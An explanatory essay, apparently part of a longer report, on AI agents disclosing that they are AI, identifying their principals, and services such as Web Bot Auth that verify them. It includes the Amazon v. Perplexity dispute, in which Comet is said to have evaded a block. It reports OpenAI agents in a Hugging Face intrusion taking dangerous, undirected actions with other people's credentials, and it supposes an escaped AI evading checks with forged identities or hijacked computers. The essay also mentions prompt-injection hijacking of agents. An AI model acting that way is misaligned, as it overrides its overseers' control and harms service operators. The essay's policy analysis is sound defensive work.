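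If the company hosts the model itself, it can switch off the faulty version for everyone without identifying any principals. It may still want to know who its customers are, because a sudden shutdown could also cause harm. A hospital that relies on the model needs a warning and time to bring in staff, while the paint maker can wait a day for its reagent.

Even a company that controls every copy of a model may miss one when shutting the model down. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. By 23 July, its teams reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they found and shut down another version still in light use.

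A developer that has released a model for download has much less control. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use and modify such models without the original developer's oversight. The developer can publish a warning but can't make anyone delete a copy.

Other companies could help enforce the recall. If agents' identifiers listed the underlying model, as Chan and colleagues suggest, a bank could refuse agents built on the withdrawn version. This depends on the identifiers being accurate, and an owner whose agent still seems to work well has a reason not to disclose that it uses the withdrawn version.

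### What services can do with a yes or no

Some safety measures require knowing only that a visitor is an AI. In their paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues describe "agent channels", which separate agents' traffic on an online service from everyone else's. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, a bank could close the agents' channel without knowing whose agents they were, and its human customers could carry on.

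On a smaller scale, the chemical supplier could accept orders of up to one kilogram from agents and require a human signature for anything larger. An order for twenty kilograms of reagent would then need a signature even if it carried the paint maker's name. An agent might instead place twenty orders of one kilogram, and the supplier would need an identifier or an account linking the orders to catch this.

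Services can encourage agents to use the channel meant for them by making it faster or allowing more requests. The researchers warned in 2025 that services might have to do this soon, because agents could learn to use pages designed for people. An agent that can use those pages has less reason to use a channel with stricter rules.

Governments could also use flags to estimate how widely agents operate in critical sectors, as Chan and colleagues suggest for agent identifiers in their visibility paper. A flag showing only that an agent took part would be enough for a rough measure, so nobody would have to collect names.

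How much the measure reveals depends on what it counts. If a payment network receives 10,000 flagged requests in an hour, they could come from 10,000 agents or from one. The network needs agent identifiers to tell the difference, but not names. A regulator who wants to know how many payments would fail if one model broke down also needs the name of the model behind each agent. 10,000 agents built on five models are less likely to all fail at once than 10,000 built on one.

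Article 50(1) will not produce these figures, because it leaves out background traffic between machines, which may be most of the activity in a bank or power company. Governments that want a count would have to require flags that services can read and ask the services to report the totals.

### An AI that answers to nobody

A rule that agents must name their principal works only if they have one. Suppose the paint maker goes out of business and nobody remembers to shut down its purchasing agent. The cloud account has credit until December and the payment card still works, so the agent keeps ordering reagent for a company that no longer exists. The agent's ID may be genuine, but there is nobody left to contact.

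An AI that has escaped from its developer and runs on computers it rents would be harder to deal with. It could honestly disclose that it is an AI and still have no principal to name. The developer might be legally responsible for letting it escape, but finding the developer would not shut down the AI.

OpenAI's agents were not in this position. As OpenAI acknowledged, no human had directed their dangerous actions, so naming a principal would have been misleading. But they still depended on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could shut them down.

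A duty to identify who is behind an AI can be useful even when there is nobody to identify. An AI without a principal still needs computing power, and usually money to pay for it, so the people best placed to stop it may be those who run banks, cloud companies and online shops. They can ask every agent for proof that a person or organisation is responsible for it, and refuse service to any that have none, without having to work out who is behind the AI.

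"Visibility into AI Agents," by Chan and colleagues, proposes checks of this kind. Financial institutions could restrict agents that lack identifiers issued by trusted companies, and cloud companies could ask customers with large deployments to show that they have safeguards.

The proof should also expire. The paint maker's agent had a real principal when it started work. If a human had to renew the agent's authority every month, it would lose access to the bank and the cloud company within a month of the last renewal, even if everyone had forgotten about it. Claire Moreau's permission to book restaurants likewise lasts only until Sunday.

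Such checks have several weaknesses:

- An AI could pose as a human customer, using forged or stolen identity documents.
- It could pay someone to sign for it, much as Daniel paid the courier. The bank would then have a real name on file, but that person might not know what the AI was doing or be able to stop it.
- It might need so little computing power that a cloud company looking for large deployments would not notice it.
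- It needs only one careless cloud company, and if it can run on hijacked computers it needs none.

The checks would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If every useful service refused unidentified agents, people might also have to use agents from a few approved companies.

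The researchers suggest limiting the number of services that require identifiers and prioritizing high-risk ones, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Under this rule, a chemical supplier would have to find out who was behind an order for reagents, but a restaurant could still accept bookings from AI agents without identifying who was behind them.

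## Would the agents that matter comply?

Someone buying reagent for a poisoning has a strong reason to make his agent leave out the AI notice and give a false name. A legitimate buyer, such as a paint maker, has little reason to do either, so honest people are the most likely to comply with both duties. The duties can still help against the poisoner if the supplier can tell that something is missing and refuse the order.

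### How many agents disclose or identify themselves

At the end of 2025, even well-known companies' agents often had no documented way of doing either. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet browser. One agent can appear in several of these groups:

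- 21 of the 30 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.
- 7 published a stable text identifier and a range of internet addresses, which websites can use to recognise the agent.
- 6 sent text resembling the line that identifies Google's Chrome browser, and connected from home or local internet addresses, so their requests looked like an ordinary person's.
- 1, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

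The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence rather than testing the agents, so some of the 21 may tell people they are AI even though no document describes it. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Makers of business agents generally left their customers to tell people about the AI, and the index can't show whether those customers did. Since August 2026, Article 50(1) has put that duty on the provider, so these figures may already be out of date for agents sold in Europe.

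However, the article does not stop an agent from imitating Chrome on a website with no human at the other end. Some companies advertise this ability. Browser Use, for example, said its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

The sample also leaves out the agents that matter most here. It includes only publicly available agents that are either popular or made by a large or prominent company. Nobody has a comparable count of privately built agents, and people who build agents for crime are unlikely to respond to researchers.

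Platforms have also been inconsistent in labelling AI-made content. For an audit in autumn 2025, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded one AI-made video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. Both tests took place before the European and Californian marking duties applied, so they measured how well platforms kept voluntary promises.

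China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Douyin, a short-video app, told creators to declare their use of AI and said it would tag suspected AI content when they didn't, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). There appears to be no published figure for the share of AI-made posts in China that now carry a label. Counts of deleted posts or punished accounts aren't enough to calculate it, because nobody knows how many unlabelled posts the platforms missed.

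### A known customer and a hidden agent

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns an agent that acted inside customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant. After a customer logs in to Amazon and tells the assistant what she wants, it clicks through the shop for her. Amazon has her name, address and card, but it alleges that Perplexity hid the agent by making Comet identify itself as Chrome.

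Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October, sets out Amazon's complaint against Perplexity. An earlier Perplexity service had bought goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, and in November 2024 Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Perplexity's agent Comet in its shop and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked it. According to the letter, within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

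Amazon said it wanted to know when an agent was shopping so that it could monitor agents and restrict those that put customers' data at risk. Security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet with prompt injection, which means planting text that the AI mistakes for its user's instructions. Another reason Amazon gave was that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

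In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity answered that Amazon was "blocking user choice with litigious bullying". It has also compared AI assistants to human ones, and a shopper who sends a human assistant to a shop does not have to tell the shop. In court, Perplexity argued that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, offers a more innocent explanation for the Chrome disguise. Websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers copy one another's identifying text. Chrome's text mentions Mozilla and Safari, and the Vivaldi browser mostly uses Chrome's text. The essay also points out that Amazon earns money from sponsored products, which an agent can ignore.

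This explains why a new browser might call itself Chrome, but not why Perplexity would change the software within a day of being blocked, if Amazon's account is right. Comet could also have kept the Chrome text for compatibility and added a separate signal whenever the assistant was in control.

#### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026 a district judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's agent from shopping on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Eight days later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

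On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser on the customer's computer contacts Amazon. The customer is therefore the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals for using an agent.

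Amazon had argued that the customer couldn't be the only one gaining access, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's own computer, and the agent would keep working without that connection. Amazon would probably be no happier with that arrangement.

Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" and must be able to set the terms on which agents enter, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its decision in place on 10 September. That appears to be the latest ruling in the case.

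None of these rulings settles whether a shopping agent has to disclose itself. The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, which require agents to identify themselves. Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments he added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), published on his blog. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted.

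So identifying the customer didn't tell Amazon that she was using an agent, which could matter when the goods are more dangerous than Amazon's. Suppose a poisoner hides instructions on a web page that the paint maker's agent reads, and the agent orders twenty kilograms of reagent for delivery to a self-storage site. The order comes from the paint maker's real account, so the supplier has the real name of the victim, not of the poisoner. A notice that software had placed the order would give the supplier a reason to ring the paint maker before shipping.

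### How little a missing notice reveals

Even if most honest agents disclosed that they were AI, a missing notice would not be suspicious. Suppose, for example, that an online service has 1,000,000 accounts. People run 800,000 of them and agents run the other 200,000, including 100 run by malicious agents. Suppose also that 95% of the honest agents and 5% of the malicious ones disclose that they are AI.

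| | Disclose that they are AI | Give no notice |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0 | 800,000 |
| **Honest agents** | 189,905 | 9,995 |
| **Malicious agents** | 5 | 95 |
| **Total** | 189,910 | 810,090 |
| **Malicious share** | 0.003% | 0.012% |

An account without a notice is more than four times as likely to be malicious as one with a notice. But the risk is still tiny, because almost all the accounts without a notice belong to people. One in 10,000 of all accounts is malicious, compared with about one in 8,500 of those without a notice. To find the 95 malicious agents in that group, the service would have to investigate all 810,090 accounts.

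Getting more honest agents to comply would barely help. If all of them disclosed, 95 of the 800,095 accounts without a notice would still be malicious agents, which is again 0.012%.

The result changes if the service can first rule out the accounts that belong to people, for instance by using the credentials that prove someone is human. That leaves 10,090 agents without a notice, of which 95, or nearly one in 100, are malicious. The service could reasonably slow those accounts down or check them. But a malicious agent could then easily avoid the checks by adding "I am an AI" to its profile.

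### Making identification a condition of entry

Supporters of identification can reply that a service can refuse, slow down or limit automated requests unless they come from an operator it can verify, so it doesn't depend on malicious agents identifying themselves. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, gives "No signature, no entry" as the first check.

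This works best where a service has a separate interface for software. People don't use the chemical supplier's ordering interface for programs, so it has none of the 800,000 innocent accounts that hide the signal in the example. The supplier can reject an unsigned request without offending a human customer.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed technical standard, provides the signature. It builds on an existing standard for signing web requests, the one ChatGPT Agent uses. For the paint maker's order, it could work like this:

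1. The company that runs the purchasing agent creates a pair of linked digital keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website.
2. When the agent sends a request, the company's software adds the address where the public key can be found, an expiry time and a signature made with the private key. The signature also covers the name of the supplier's site.
3. The supplier's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. A thief who copies the signature can't use it at a different site or after it expires.
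4. The server looks up its rule for that company, and accepts the request, limits it or refuses it.

A valid signature proves that whoever sent the request controls a key published on a particular website. If the supplier already knows that website's owner, it knows which company to contact when the agent sends the same order four hundred times. It can limit that company's requests while it waits for an answer, without restricting other companies' agents.

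The signature doesn't show which of the company's customers wanted the reagent, or whether that customer approved the order. A hijacked agent's requests carry valid signatures too. Loosemore therefore adds that the service should ask for evidence of what the person allowed the agent to do, and should set its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. The person then gets a receipt, so she can challenge what the agent did.

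A signature identifies who is behind an agent better than a bare AI notice does. Anyone can type the notice, and a service that receives it from 189,910 accounts can't tell which five are malicious. A poisoner can't produce a reputable company's signature without its private key, so he has to become that company's customer or find an operator the supplier will accept. A company that wants suppliers to keep accepting its signature has a reason to check its customers. Since the key belongs to a company that runs agents, the supplier also learns that software is placing the order, which Amazon didn't learn from a customer's login.

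A service that admitted only agents with signed requests would have turned away 29 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues counted. For ordinary purchases, it makes more sense to slow or limit unsigned requests first and refuse them once signing is common. A supplier of dangerous reagents has less reason to wait, because a legitimate buyer, such as a paint maker, can order by telephone instead.

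### Ways around the rule

**Ordinary browsers.** The poisoner can bypass the software entrance by sending his agent to the web page that people use. Loosemore warns that an agent working in a customer's own browser may send a service the same account details and device signals as the customer would. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so the supplier can't require signatures on that page without shutting out its human customers. Software that tracks visitors' behaviour can sometimes detect automation, but it can't show whether the customer authorised the agent's actions.

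Loosemore concludes that services should limit the action itself, whoever seems to be performing it. For the reagent, they would check the buyer and the delivery address on every order for twenty kilograms. This would delay honest human buyers somewhat, but it would still work when an agent has no signature or notice and convincingly imitates Chrome.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer can buy a web address, publish a key on it and send correctly signed orders within a few hours. The signature would lead to a website with no real organization behind it. The supplier therefore has to decide which operators to trust, either by checking each one or by relying on somebody else's list.

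**Stolen credentials.** An agent with somebody else's password or signing key passes as the credential's owner, as OpenAI's agents did when they used other people's accounts during the Hugging Face incident.

#### Honest users at the door

Stricter entry rules also keep out people with harmless reasons for using an agent. A hobbyist who runs her own agent may have no recognised company to sign for it. If a list of trusted operators contains only large firms, a small company with a better agent may never get the customers it needs to become known.

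A service can also use identification to keep out competitors. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see people's passwords. Amazon also wants agents to respect a shop's decision about whether to take part, and it had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse. So Amazon might have blocked Muse even if the agent had identified itself on every page.

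This gives agent makers a reason to hide their agents. If a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, honest companies lose customers to those whose agents imitate Chrome, and the shop has less information than before. Educated Guesswork adds that the same reasoning could let a website dictate other software choices, for example by forbidding ad blockers and suing a browser maker whose browser didn't disclose that it had one.

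A shop that wants agents to identify themselves has to admit at least some of those that do. It may still have good reasons to refuse others, such as Amazon's legitimate worries about hijacking. It could publish its conditions for admission, apply them equally to its own agents and its competitors', and tell a rejected operator what to fix. The chemical supplier has an easier choice than Amazon because the supplier has no shopping agent of its own to protect.
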